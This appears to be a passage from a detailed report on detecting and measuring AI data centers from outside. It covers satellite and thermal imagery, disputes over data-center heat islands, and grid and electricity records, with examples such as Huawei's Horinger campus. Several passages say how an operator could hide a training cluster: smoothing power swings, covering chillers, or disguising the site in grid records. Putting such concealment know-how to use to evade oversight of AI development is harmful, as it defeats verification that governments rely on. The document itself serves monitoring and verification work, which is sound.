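
This is a good use of imagery because it distinguishes buildings that would look the same at lower resolution. But cooling towers are evidence of a lot of power used in a small space, not of AI. Cottier and Bye also had Huawei documents indicating that the campus uses servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

That left four buildings that looked complete, and the cooling model put their IT power capacity at 286 MW. Two signs suggested that most of them were running. There seemed to be condensed water vapour above at least one cooling tower, and some of the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them. A satellite may record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour.

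Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the first three buildings seem to have been running by June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. These are the dates of the images in which analysts saw the evidence, so operation may have begun earlier. For the fourth building, the analysts relied on a local government notice that recorded a completion filing around 23 September 2026, and they allowed three months for installing servers.

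As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's operational IT power at 170 MW. The missing building explains only part of the difference from 286 MW. Epoch AI also multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Without that adjustment, the estimate for the three buildings would be about 224 MW. The adjustment may well be sensible, but satellite images can't show how many racks are empty, and the area-wide figure may not apply to Huawei's buildings.

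Epoch also checked its cooling estimate of 286 MW against other equipment. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press report on the study. The estimate falls between these figures, which makes a large error in the capacity less likely, but the check doesn't show how much of that capacity Huawei uses.

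The number of chips is much less certain than the power. Cottier and Bye took Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that each chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

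As a plausibility check, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger would have taken 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. That share is believable for one of the company's main sites, but it shows only that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, not that it installed them there.

How Horinger compares with American sites also depends on which chips it uses. Its IT power is about 18% of the 946 MW at Colossus 2, but Epoch estimates that it has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A government that judged China's progress from cooling towers alone would overestimate Horinger's capacity relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of about two and a half.

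So Epoch's method works outside the United States, at least for a publicly known site. As Xataka points out, Huawei had already announced the Horinger site, and an official ceremony in October 2023 marked the start of land clearing. Even then, Epoch needed Chinese company and government documents to interpret the images.

### Which chips, and whose

Pictures reveal little about computing capacity, as the Omaha site shows. Epoch AI assigns the same IT power to every building there, including two that Google has not yet built, but it assigns them very different computing capacities.

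| Omaha building | Operational | IT power | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The last building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first. The difference comes from assumptions about which chips Google will have when each building opens. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from estimates of what the owner has bought, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. This method is reasonable for a company that installs new chips as they arrive, but it would fail for one that stockpiled chips or replaced the old ones in an existing building. If Google put the newest chips into Building 1 and kept the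 same power and cooling, the building would look the same from above.

Owners sometimes disclose how many chips a data center has. Epoch AI concluded from images that the turbines and batteries at Colossus 2 looked ready, but its count of 110,000 GB200 chips also drew on tweets by Elon Musk, 404 Media reported. A direct count makes the estimate of computing capacity more reliable, and Epoch AI trusts it more than cooling equipment as a guide to IT power. It is available only when someone with inside knowledge discloses it.

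It is often uncertain who uses a data center, too. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular data center are often secret. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as a speculative user of the Omaha site. The data center company VNET has a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, more than Huawei's. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

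Even an analyst who had identified the owner, the user and the chips could not tell from a satellite image what the chips were doing. The same building can be used to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. This leaves a gap in Epoch's record, and the missing information is what a government would most need to tell whether a rival is breaking a limit on training.

### What the coverage figures mean

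When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it estimated that the 13 sites listed had about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By mid-September 2026, the database had 86 sites with 44% of the worldwide total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimated share for 6 November 2026 is 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for the share of chips in known buildings is probably out of date, because it is 15%, the same as the launch estimate.

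The 45% figure is the share of AI computing capacity that Epoch AI has catalogued so far, not the share of AI data centers that outsiders can find. Because it measures capacity rather than the number of sites, a few very large sites count for a great deal. Epoch AI also leaves out, with some exceptions, sites that opened before 2024, and many of the missing chips are surely in data centers that their owners openly advertise.

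The rise from 15% to 45% also reflects Epoch's effort more than how visible data centers are. Epoch expanded its coverage beyond the United States and added more than 70 sites, which didn't require better satellites. If it doubled its staff again, coverage might rise further without deliberately hidden sites becoming any easier to find.

Epoch's interval for coverage runs from 30% to 78%, so between 22% and 70% of the world's AI computing capacity could be at sites outside the database. The uncertainty arises because Epoch has to estimate both the chips at each site and the total in the world. The range is too wide for anyone to use the database to show that a large cluster is missing from it.

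Epoch AI does not report how many sites its analysts found from imagery alone and how many they first found through documents, a count that would help show how well image search works. It lists imagery among its sources for discovery, and the closest example of finding sites from imagery alone is in New Albany, Ohio. While looking for one of Meta's Prometheus sites, its staff came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers they had not known about, but they were searching a business park where they already expected to find a data center.

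The other discoveries that Epoch describes, including Madison County, Goodnight and Abilene, began with written sources. Cottier and Bye mention a broad search for AI data centers across China's major hubs, which also started from places known for data centers. According to Epoch AI, the database had 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW as of late November 2026. None of the examples Epoch has described in detail came from searching areas where it had no prior lead.

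Searching satellite images without documents might still work. Epoch has had little reason to try it, since reading the news takes less work and most owners want publicity. A fair test would give analysts images of a large region but no documents, then compare the sites they flagged with a complete list of the region's data centers. It would have to count the data centers they missed and the warehouses and factories they flagged by mistake.

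## Heat as seen from space and from the air

Thermal infrared images can help show whether a finished data center is running, because cooling equipment warms up when it works and emits more infrared radiation. They are much less useful for estimating how many megawatts the site uses, because nearly all of its heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, which a thermal camera barely detects.

### What a thermal camera records

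Every surface emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it gets warmer. For a perfect emitter, the amount is

radiation = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre

where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). At 27°C this comes to about 460 W per square metre, and each further degree adds about 6 W.

The surfaces of a data center's cooling equipment radiate very little of the heat the site has to remove. Suppose a 100 MW site has one hectare of air-cooled units whose surfaces are 10°C warmer than the ground around them. Those surfaces emit about 60 W more per square metre than the ground does, or 0.6 MW in total. More than 99% of the site's heat goes into the air that the fans blow out. Clear air is almost transparent at the wavelengths thermal cameras use, so the image shows the warm metal under the exhaust and very little of the exhaust itself. Cooling towers are even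 harder to interpret in thermal images, because much of their heat goes into evaporating water and doesn't raise the temperature of anything nearby. On a hot, dry day, the air leaving a tower can even be cooler than the air around it.

How warm a surface looks also depends on its material. Emissivity is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that a real surface gives off. Concrete, paint and most roofing membranes have an emissivity of around 0.9, but bare metal may be at 0.2 or less, and it mostly reflects radiation from the cold sky. Under a sky that radiates like a surface at −20°C, a bare metal roof at 30°C with an emissivity of 0.2 would look like an ordinary surface at about −8°C, so an analyst who didn't know the roof was metal would underestimate its temperature by about 38 degrees.

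Thermal cameras use two infrared bands that pass through clear air but not cloud. Long-wave cameras record roughly 8–14 micrometres, where surfaces at everyday temperatures emit most strongly. Mid-wave cameras record roughly 3–5 micrometres, where the radiation is weaker but rises faster with temperature, by about 4% per degree near room temperature, compared with 1.6% in the long-wave band. A telescope of a given width also resolves finer detail at shorter wavelengths, which helps small satellites such as SatVu's take sharp pictures. But sunlight also contains mid-wave infrared, so during the day a shiny roof can look hot when it is only reflecting the sun.

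The best time to look for a data center's heat is usually just before dawn. A dark roof in summer sun can reach 60°C, which is hotter than most cooling equipment, but it loses most of that heat overnight, while the data center keeps running. *Spatially concentrated heat emissions from data centers lead to localized urban warming* (Hu, Shehabi and colleagues) estimates that California's data centers gave off between 5.5 and 5.7 gigawatts of heat throughout July 2023, with little difference between day and night. This estimate is an input to the paper's climate model, not a measurement, but it is consistent with owners running such expensive equipment day and night.

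Pixel size determines whether the warm equipment is visible. The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 take free thermal pictures with pixels 100 metres wide and together pass over each place every eight days, according to *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), a paper on a temperature dataset for cities. Each pixel covers as much ground as about 800 pixels 3.5 metres wide. If cooling units that look 10°C warmer than their surroundings fill a tenth of a Landsat pixel, the whole pixel looks only about 1°C warmer. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on a city temperature simulator, puts Landsat's accuracy at about 3°C, and worse in cities. Researchers can detect smaller changes by averaging many pictures and comparing neighbouring places, but they have to know where to look.

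### Why the coolers stand out and the district does not

A 100 MW data center on a 10-hectare site gives off a great deal of heat for its area:

100,000,000 W ÷ 100,000 m² = 1,000 W per square metre

This is about as much as the midday sun delivers on a clear day. If the same heat spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km, it would come to almost nothing:

100,000,000 W ÷ (π × 10,000² m²) ≈ 0.3 W per square metre

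If the ground could lose heat only by radiation, at 6 W per degree, 0.3 W would warm it by about 0.05°C. In practice, wind would carry much of the heat away, so the warming would be smaller. No satellite could distinguish such a change from the effects of ordinary weather.

The cooling units are different because the heat passes through them before it spreads out. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air-cooled equipment blows out air 8–14°C warmer than the surrounding air. The coils that heat this air must be warmer still, and a camera overhead may detect them between the fan blades. A row of such units several metres wide can fill whole pixels in an image with 3.5-metre resolution.

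Newer chips may make this contrast stronger. Nvidia's latest racks can take in cooling water at 45°C, and the water is hotter still when it leaves, so the outdoor coolers it runs through would stand out clearly on a cool night. Each megawatt might then be easier to see in a thermal image, which would partly offset the greater computing capacity that newer chips get from each megawatt. However, operators don't have to run the water that hot, and an owner trying to hide a cluster would have a reason not to.

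### The dispute over heat islands

A March 2026 preprint reported that data centers warm the land for kilometres around them, but it was almost certainly wrong about the cause of the warming, and a later study found almost no warming. If data centers did have this effect, an observer could search for clusters with free, coarse satellite data.

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments for 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-metre squares. They began with more than 11,000 data center locations and kept the 8,472 that lay outside dense urban areas, so that factories and traffic would affect the results less. After removing seasonal patterns and outliers, they had 6,733 data points. For each site they calculated

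temperature change = average in the month the site opened − average over the preceding months

The average change was 2.07°C and the largest was 9.1°C. Warming of 1°C extended as far as 4.5 km from the sites, and some effect reached 10 km. Lengthening the comparison period from one year to ten barely changed the average.

But Marinoni and colleagues compared each site only with its own past. They describe no control sites, such as new warehouses or unchanged fields, so they cannot separate heat from servers from the effects of new roofs and roads. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, argues that concrete roofs and car parks could account for all the reported warming. He adds that most of the sites were only around 10–20 MW and that operators bring servers into use gradually, so waste heat should not cause a sudden jump at opening. Judge works for the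 Uptime Institute, which serves the data center industry, and his article gives no calculation for the roofs. A rough calculation does support his point about size. Warming the ground by 1°C out to 4.5 km, an area of 64 square kilometres, takes about 380 MW at 6 W per square metre, which is some 20 to 40 times what sites of 10–20 MW can give off. The real requirement would be higher, because wind would remove much more heat than the air would radiate back.

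The smallest change the preprint reports at any site, a warming of 0.3°C, is also odd. Monthly temperatures vary with the weather, so some of the thousands of sites should have been cooler than usual in the month they opened. Filtering or averaging the data may explain why none were. Marinoni and colleagues also suggest that their approach might explain an unusual warming of about 2°C in Aragon, a Spanish region of some 48,000 square kilometres. By the same rule of thumb, that much warming would take more than 500 gigawatts, over ten times what all of Spain normally uses.

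Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation was lead author of the study that contradicts them, published in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarises it for the journal's publisher. Jing's team used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, with control sites, analysing day and night separately.

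By day, the ground was 1.8–2.2°C cooler once a data center was operating, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open fields it replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to notice, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. Across the whole cluster of sites, several kilometres wide, night-time warming stayed below 0.3°C. At sites in dry and continental climates, night-time warming began during construction, before any servers were running. The team calculated that warming on the scale the preprint describes would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers can release.

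Jing's design is much better suited to the question, because control sites and night-time readings can separate the effect of the servers from that of the buildings. The daytime figure deserves more caution because it comes from a single site whose construction and operating periods were clearly separate, according to HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a partisan account. The figure also depends on the roof and on the land that was there before. A dark roof in place of a forest would probably have the opposite effect. The strongest argument against the preprint is the energy calculation, which doesn't depend on the roof or the land.

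Data centers do warm the air nearby. Between June and October 2025, researchers at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with temperature sensors around four sites of 36 to 169 MW in the Phoenix area. The air downwind was on average 0.7–0.9°C warmer than the air upwind, and at most 2.2°C warmer. The warming was detectable up to about 500 metres away. Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026) reports that these figures come from only five drives, so the averages could change with more data. The figures are consistent with Jing's results, which allow for slight warming of the air within a few hundred metres of the vents in dry climates.

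| Research | Measurement | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marinoni and colleagues | Surface temperature, 500 m grid | Each site with its own past | 2.07°C warmer on average; some effect out to 10 km |
| Jing's team | Surface temperature, day and night | Control sites, before and after opening | 1.8–2.2°C cooler by day; under 0.3°C warmer by night |
| Arizona State University | Air temperature, from cars | Downwind with upwind | 0.7–0.9°C warmer on average; detectable to about 500 m |

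Dense groups of data centers may be an exception to the rule that districts don't warm measurably. Hu and colleagues divide California into squares 4 km wide and estimate that data centers in some of them add more than 20 W per square metre, or at least 320 MW per square. That is about 60 times the density of the 100 MW example spread over its 10 km circle, and could well have a local effect. The effect would be hard to prove from temperatures alone. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* compared weather stations in July and found that Slough, which has about 40 data centers, was just over one degree warmer than two nearby towns. But Slough is also an industrial town, and a single month's comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from servers. A district with that many data centers would also already be widely known.

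### SatVu's picture of a bitcoin mine

The best-known high-resolution thermal image of a data center shows a bitcoin mining site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released the 3.5-metre resolution image on 16 December 2025 and said it revealed "operational activity exactly as it happens". SatVu says distinct heat signatures across the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

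SatVu did not identify the satellite that took the picture or give the picture's date in its release. HotSat-2 can't have taken it, because SatVu launched that satellite three months after the release. The picture most likely came from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, whose camera failed in December 2023 after about six months in orbit. If so, the picture was about two years old when SatVu presented it as near-real-time, and it could not have shown what was happening at Rockdale in 2025.

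The claim about active and dormant sections is believable. A chiller that is switched off soon cools to the temperature of its surroundings, and a transformer warms up as it carries more current. The energy lost in a transformer's windings rises with the square of the current, so at half load they give off a quarter of the heat they do at full load. A transformer that is connected but supplies no power stays slightly warm, so an analyst would need to see a clear temperature difference between neighbouring units before calling one dormant.

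A single picture can't support SatVu's broader claim that thermal images show how energy use shifts over time. The release gives no temperatures or estimate in megawatts, and doesn't compare the image with the operator's meter readings. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeats the company's account without an independent check. The article also reports that SatVu's imaging works day and night, and that a future constellation could revisit a place up to 20 times a day. Thermal imaging does work in darkness, which can even help, but cloud obstructs it. If cloud covers a site all day, 20 passes may produce no usable picture.

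The choice of site is the most instructive part for anyone looking for AI clusters, because an AI cluster with the same cooling equipment and load would look the same in a thermal image.

### Pictures from drones and aircraft

A drone can take far sharper thermal pictures than any commercial satellite because it flies closer. A common thermal camera for drones has 640 by 512 pixels. From a height of 120 metres with a typical lens, each pixel covers roughly 10–15 centimetres of the ground, so one of the 5.5-metre fans on Google's Omaha cooling towers would span about 40 pixels. An analyst could see which units were warm and often which fans were turning.

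Drones can also fly below the clouds, return every hour and look at a building from the side. A side view might show where warm air leaves Amazon's standard data center. Visits at night and over several days can rule out errors such as photographing a site during maintenance or mistaking a sun-warmed roof for one heated by the equipment inside.

This makes drones a good way to tell whether a known building is running. Aerial thermal images have already shown which of xAI's gas turbines in Memphis were hot. However, the operator needs permission to fly, or at least needs nobody to stop the flight. That is realistic for journalists in the United States or inspectors under an agreement, but much less so for a government trying to observe a rival's secret site.

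### What heat adds to search, confirmation and measurement

Heat is a poor way to search for unknown clusters. Free thermal images cover whole countries, but their pixels are so large that the warm equipment blends into its surroundings. In Jing's study, the researchers knew where all 12 data centers were and when they had opened, yet found negligible warming directly over them at night. Someone scanning similar images without that knowledge would very likely have missed them, and by day might have noticed only that a few roofs were unusually cool.

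Sharper thermal images would show the cooling equipment, but also many other warm objects. Lagonsin reports that SatVu proposes to use its images to monitor steel and cement works, gas flares and power stations. A wide search for heat would pick up all of these, along with bitcoin mines and ordinary data centers. An analyst could exclude many of them by their shape, but would then be relying on visible-light images as much as on heat.

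A satellite detects heat only if the heat warms a surface that is in view and large enough to affect a pixel, so Wasil and colleagues' expectation that infrared would reveal data centers that ordinary images miss holds only in some cases. An owner who roofed over the chillers would still need openings for the exhaust, and the surfaces around them might well show up in a 3.5-metre image. Heat that leaves through distant vents would be much harder to find.

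None of the studies described here measured how often heat alone would reveal an AI cluster, or how many other sites an analyst would flag by mistake. SatVu's image shows one site that the company already knew about. The heat-island research also started from lists of known data centers, and examined their effect on the neighbourhood. None of this work supports a claim that infrared satellites would find, for example, nine out of ten clusters above a certain size.

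Heat is much more useful once there is a suspected site. If a large building has rows of chillers and nobody has announced what it is for, a thermal image taken before dawn can show whether the chillers are running. This would rule out unfinished projects and empty buildings. Such an image would also have strengthened Epoch AI's evidence that Huawei's buildings at Horinger were running. A cold site is weaker evidence than a warm one, because the owner may have paused the work or the image may have been taken at the wrong moment. A car with good thermometers might also detect a running site of 36 MW or more from the street, if the wind is steady and there is no other large heat source nearby.

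Estimating the load is harder, because temperature is only part of the calculation. For an air-cooled site,

heat removed = air density × specific heat of air × airflow × temperature rise

Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 7,500 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 11°C, the middle of the range that the Arizona State University researchers report. A thermal image might allow a rough guess at the temperature rise, but across their full range the estimate of heat output would vary by a factor of about 1.8 even if the airflow were known exactly. The airflow depends on fan speed, which a single thermal image doesn't show. For cooling towers, the estimate also requires the humidity.

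Counting only the warm units can still overestimate the load, because an operator may run every unit slowly instead of running half of them at full speed. This often saves electricity, since a fan at half speed uses about an eighth of the power it uses at full speed. If Google ran all seven of the oversized towers on one of its Omaha buildings at once, an analyst who assumed every warm tower was working at full capacity would overestimate the load by a factor of two, as would an analyst using an ordinary photograph.

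Repeated pictures are better for following changes at one site. If a row of chillers is cold in March and warm in June, the owner has probably brought more servers into use, and an analyst can infer this without knowing the airflow. These comparisons work best in similar weather and at the same hour. They could help show when a new building at Horinger came into use, but probably not whether 76% or 100% of its racks were full. For a figure in megawatts, it is better to find out how much electricity the site receives.

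## Electricity use and grid-connection records

The utility that supplies a data center tracks the site's electricity use for billing. Its records give a more accurate measure of the load than counting cooling fans, and they often begin before construction. Investigators have found hidden loads of tens of kilowatts with a utility's help, but little of this evidence is available without that help for sites much smaller than 100 MW.

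### From the connection request to the bill

A developer that wants tens of megawatts first sends the utility a connection request with the location, the peak load and the date when it needs power. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the load. If they can't, the utility plans and builds a new line or substation, which may need a regulator's approval. Once the site is running, a meter records its consumption, commonly at intervals of 15 minutes to an hour.

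The study file can contain a lot of detail, because grid operators increasingly ask for a computer model of how a site will react when the voltage drops. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Southern Company, an American utility, wants models of the site as planned, as built and with its final settings. On 26 October 2026 the board of NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, adopted its first standards for large computing loads, including one on connection studies and modeling data, but they are not yet enforceable. Cheerla found no model of a specific data center that anyone had successfully tested against a later grid disturbance, so the file is better evidence that a large computing load exists than of how it behaves.

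The public sees much less, and later.

| Record | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request and study | No public national list; some grid operators publish totals | Usually confidential; some operators publish totals | State-owned grid companies keep them |
| Permits and approvals | Often public before or during construction, depending on the state | Planning applications usually public before construction | Local governments publish some approvals and completion notices |
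| One site's consumption | Confidential | Sites of 500 kW and above report yearly to an EU database, which publishes only totals | Confidential |
| A region's consumption | Hourly, within hours; yearly by utility, about ten months after the year ends | Hourly or finer, within about an hour | Monthly by sector, a few weeks after the month ends |

The EU rule exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, and a government could easily put a secret cluster in that category. Ireland publishes the combined metered electricity use of its data centers, which was 22% of the country's total in 2024. It published that figure in mid-2025, without naming individual sites.

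Even in the United States, nobody can download a grid-connection queue for data centers like the public ones for planned power plants, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Three people spent most of a summer building the company's first dataset from state air permits, company websites, investor filings and local news. They found OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas in 312 pages of permit documents under the name Longhorn Data Center, and Meta has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Such names make it slower to identify the owner but leave the site on record, whereas a government hiding its own cluster could choose not to publish the permit.

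### Flat over the day, uneven over seconds

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night than in the day, but a data center's load stays high around the clock. A data center that draws a constant 10 MW uses 87,600 megawatt-hours a year. Over longer periods, the load rises as the owner installs servers and in hot weather, when cooling takes more power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) shows this summer rise in part of a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs.

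The load of a training cluster can swing sharply over a few seconds because each GPU works on its own share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before any can start the next round. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can fall close to idle during the exchange. Each cycle lasts from a second or less to tens of seconds. In the H100 training job they measured, most of the energy in the swings lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). They put the swings from large jobs at tens or hundreds of megawatts.

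*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on a power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when communication starts. Meta limits its GB200s to about 1 kW each. If all of them dropped by the same fraction at once, the fall would be

83,000 × 1 kW × 0.8 ≈ 66 MW

An ordinary billing meter averages over many minutes, so it would miss a load that swings every few seconds. Utilities also have faster recorders, which commonly take 30 or 60 readings a second. According to Cheerla, about a year of such readings at Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia's data center region, showed a load that rose and fell at about 0.40 Hz, or once every two and a half seconds. Engineers at first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

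A regular swing in power use could help show whether the chips are training a model, which imagery and heat can't. GPUs answering chatbot questions are less likely to speed up and slow down together than those training a model, because users send their questions at different times. But faulty or badly matched power equipment can also cause regular swings. Dominion traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation that lasted two hours to the backup power supplies in a data center, and the owner confirmed the cause. An analyst would need to rule out such equipment problems before treating an oscillation as evidence of training.

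The swings are also becoming easier to remove, and owners with nothing to hide are removing them to protect the grid. Southern Company limits a site's swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW, far below the 66 MW in the example. Ardestani and colleagues wrote software that gives GPUs unneeded arithmetic whenever the real work pauses. On a cluster the size of the whole site, it removed the training pulses completely and slowed training by less than 3%.

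Nvidia's GB200 has a similar function that can hold a GPU's power above a set floor. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of maximum power, the job used 10.5% more energy. Batteries or capacitors waste less energy, and the EasyRider design uses a rack's power supply to stretch a drop in power from milliseconds to 30 seconds or more. Because these methods can smooth a training job's load, a smooth load is not evidence against training, though a visible rhythm is good evidence of a large synchronized job.

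### Distorted voltage near data centers

The voltage in a wall socket should rise and fall in a smooth wave, 60 times a second in America and 50 in Europe and China. Electronic power supplies can draw current unevenly, which adds faster waves, called harmonics, to the voltage. Engineers measure the combined size of these harmonics as a percentage of the main wave, called total harmonic distortion, and the usual American limit for the voltage supplied to homes is 8%.

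Bloomberg compared data center locations with readings taken by about 770,000 Whisker Labs home sensors from February to October 2024. heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that more than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles (32 km) of major data centers, and that more than three quarters of the distorted readings came from within 50 miles. Tom's Hardware also gives the 50-mile distance.

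These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all monitored homes lies within the same distances. Data centers and homes both cluster around cities, so a large share of undistorted homes may be just as close. A 20-mile radius also covers more than 3,200 square kilometres, enough for many factories, solar installations and car chargers. Energy Connects' *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* reports that roughly 70% of the homes with worrying distortion are in ten utility territories, including those around Chicago, Denver and Seattle. Data Phoenix finds the link to data centers compelling but accepts that the analysis can't identify a single cause.

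Harmonics might help a utility that measures them at a customer's own connection. They seem weak for finding unknown clusters, because the association covers whole metropolitan areas and the sensors have to be inside people's homes.

### Other customers with the same load

Many other customers also draw a constant 10 MW. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this range is a 70% confidence interval and that Pilz and Heim consider it probably an undercount, because it misses many Chinese sites and data centers that companies run for themselves.

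Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI clusters in electricity use. The US Energy Information Administration counted 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also run day and night. At 1 MW, similar sites include supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kW there are millions in the United States alone.

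A utility can rule out some large electricity users. It knows which customers run smelters, and an electric steel furnace's irregular load looks quite different from a training cycle. Cryptocurrency mining computers work independently, so a mine's load shouldn't show the rhythm of AI chips pausing to exchange data. An AI cluster with smoothed power use wouldn't show it either, though. An ordinary data center is harder to exclude, especially if it also contains some AI servers.

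Grid faults can also help identify data centers. When the voltage dips, a data center may switch to batteries and then to diesel generators, taking its load off the grid for minutes or hours. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center load in Dominion's area left the grid this way after a single fault on a high-voltage line. A utility could search its records for large unexplained customers whose load drops off after a voltage dip and later returns.

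Looking for drops in load during voltage dips would miss some data centers, because the same site may respond differently each time. Cheerla describes one that dropped about a fifth of its load in one dip and all of it in a milder one. Many sites switch to backup power only after several dips in a row. Cryptocurrency mines also drop load, and they account for 28 of the 32 large events the Texas grid operator has analysed since January 2023.

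### How utilities find illegal cryptocurrency mines

Miners who steal electricity have already tested how well a utility can find hidden computers. The basic check compares the energy that enters a neighbourhood's supply line with the readings on its customers' meters:

unexplained energy = energy supplied − metered consumption − expected losses

If the remainder is large, inspectors can measure smaller and smaller sections of the line until they reach the building.

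Malaysia has the largest well-documented campaign against illegal cryptocurrency mining. In November 2025 its energy ministry said that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to such mining since 2020, at nearly 14,000 premises. At an assumed price of 0.5 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the losses equal an average load of about 185 MW nationwide, or 13 kW per premises. The typical mine must have drawn more than this while running, since few would have operated for the whole period. Even so, the utility found loads hundreds of times smaller than a 10 MW cluster.

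A utility can also miss a computing site. In 2021, police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham that they suspected was a cannabis farm, because people had reported visitors at odd hours and a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining cryptocurrency, and the utility then confirmed that somebody had tapped its supply.

China's experience is more worrying for anyone relying on utilities to find large clusters. The government banned bitcoin mining in 2021, and state-owned companies run nearly all of the grid. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20% in September. The real share is uncertain because the estimate relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. If the estimate was roughly right, miners were drawing about 2 gigawatts despite the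 ban. They probably spread this over many small sites, and some local officials may have ignored them.

In one respect, an AI cluster would be harder for a utility to notice than these cases suggest, because most of the miners were stealing electricity. A cluster that pays its bills leaves no gap between the power supplied and the power metered, so the utility would have to look for it by how much power it draws and how that varies over time. It would then have to check whether the customer really is the paper mill or warehouse it claims to be.

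That search still seems practical for large clusters. Any customer drawing more than 10 MW already has a contract, a named account and usually its own connection study. A country might have hundreds or a few thousand such customers, many of them well-known factories, and inspectors could visit those whose power use nobody could explain. A 100 kW threshold would produce far too many candidates.

### When the state that is hiding the cluster controls the utility

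A government that runs the grid can keep a cluster out of every public record by registering the site as a chemical plant, withholding the connection study and leaving the consumption out of its statistics. Wasil and colleagues suggest getting around this by obtaining grid data through espionage or placing devices that measure activity on the grid. Stolen data could be nearly as useful as cooperation, because a government can't safely falsify the records its grid engineers work from. They need to know the true load at each substation to balance the grid, even if nobody tells them what the electricity is for.

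Without a spy, an outsider can still photograph the lines and substations. Their size depends on the current they have to carry:

power = √3 × voltage × current

This formula, which leaves out a small correction, is for the three-phase supply that large customers use. It shows why bigger loads need higher voltages and more visible equipment.

| Load | Suitable voltage | Current | Likely connection |
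|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 35 kV | 165 amps | One buried cable from an existing substation |
| 100 MW | 110 kV | 525 amps | High-voltage line or cable and a substation on site |
| 1,000 MW | 500 kV | 1,155 amps | Major transmission line and a large substation, usually with a second line as backup |

An analyst is unlikely to notice the grid connection of a 10 MW site. A 100 MW site normally has a visible substation, and the substation and lines of a 1,000 MW site would be very hard to hide. This applies only to sites that need a new connection. A cluster could instead take over the supply of a closed aluminium smelter without adding lines or changing how the substation looks. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year, at about 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, draws roughly 800 MW.

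New power stations that feed the public grid provide even less information about a particular customer. China adds several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year, so one more gigawatt could serve almost any purpose. Plants built for a single site, which may never connect to the grid, are a separate problem.

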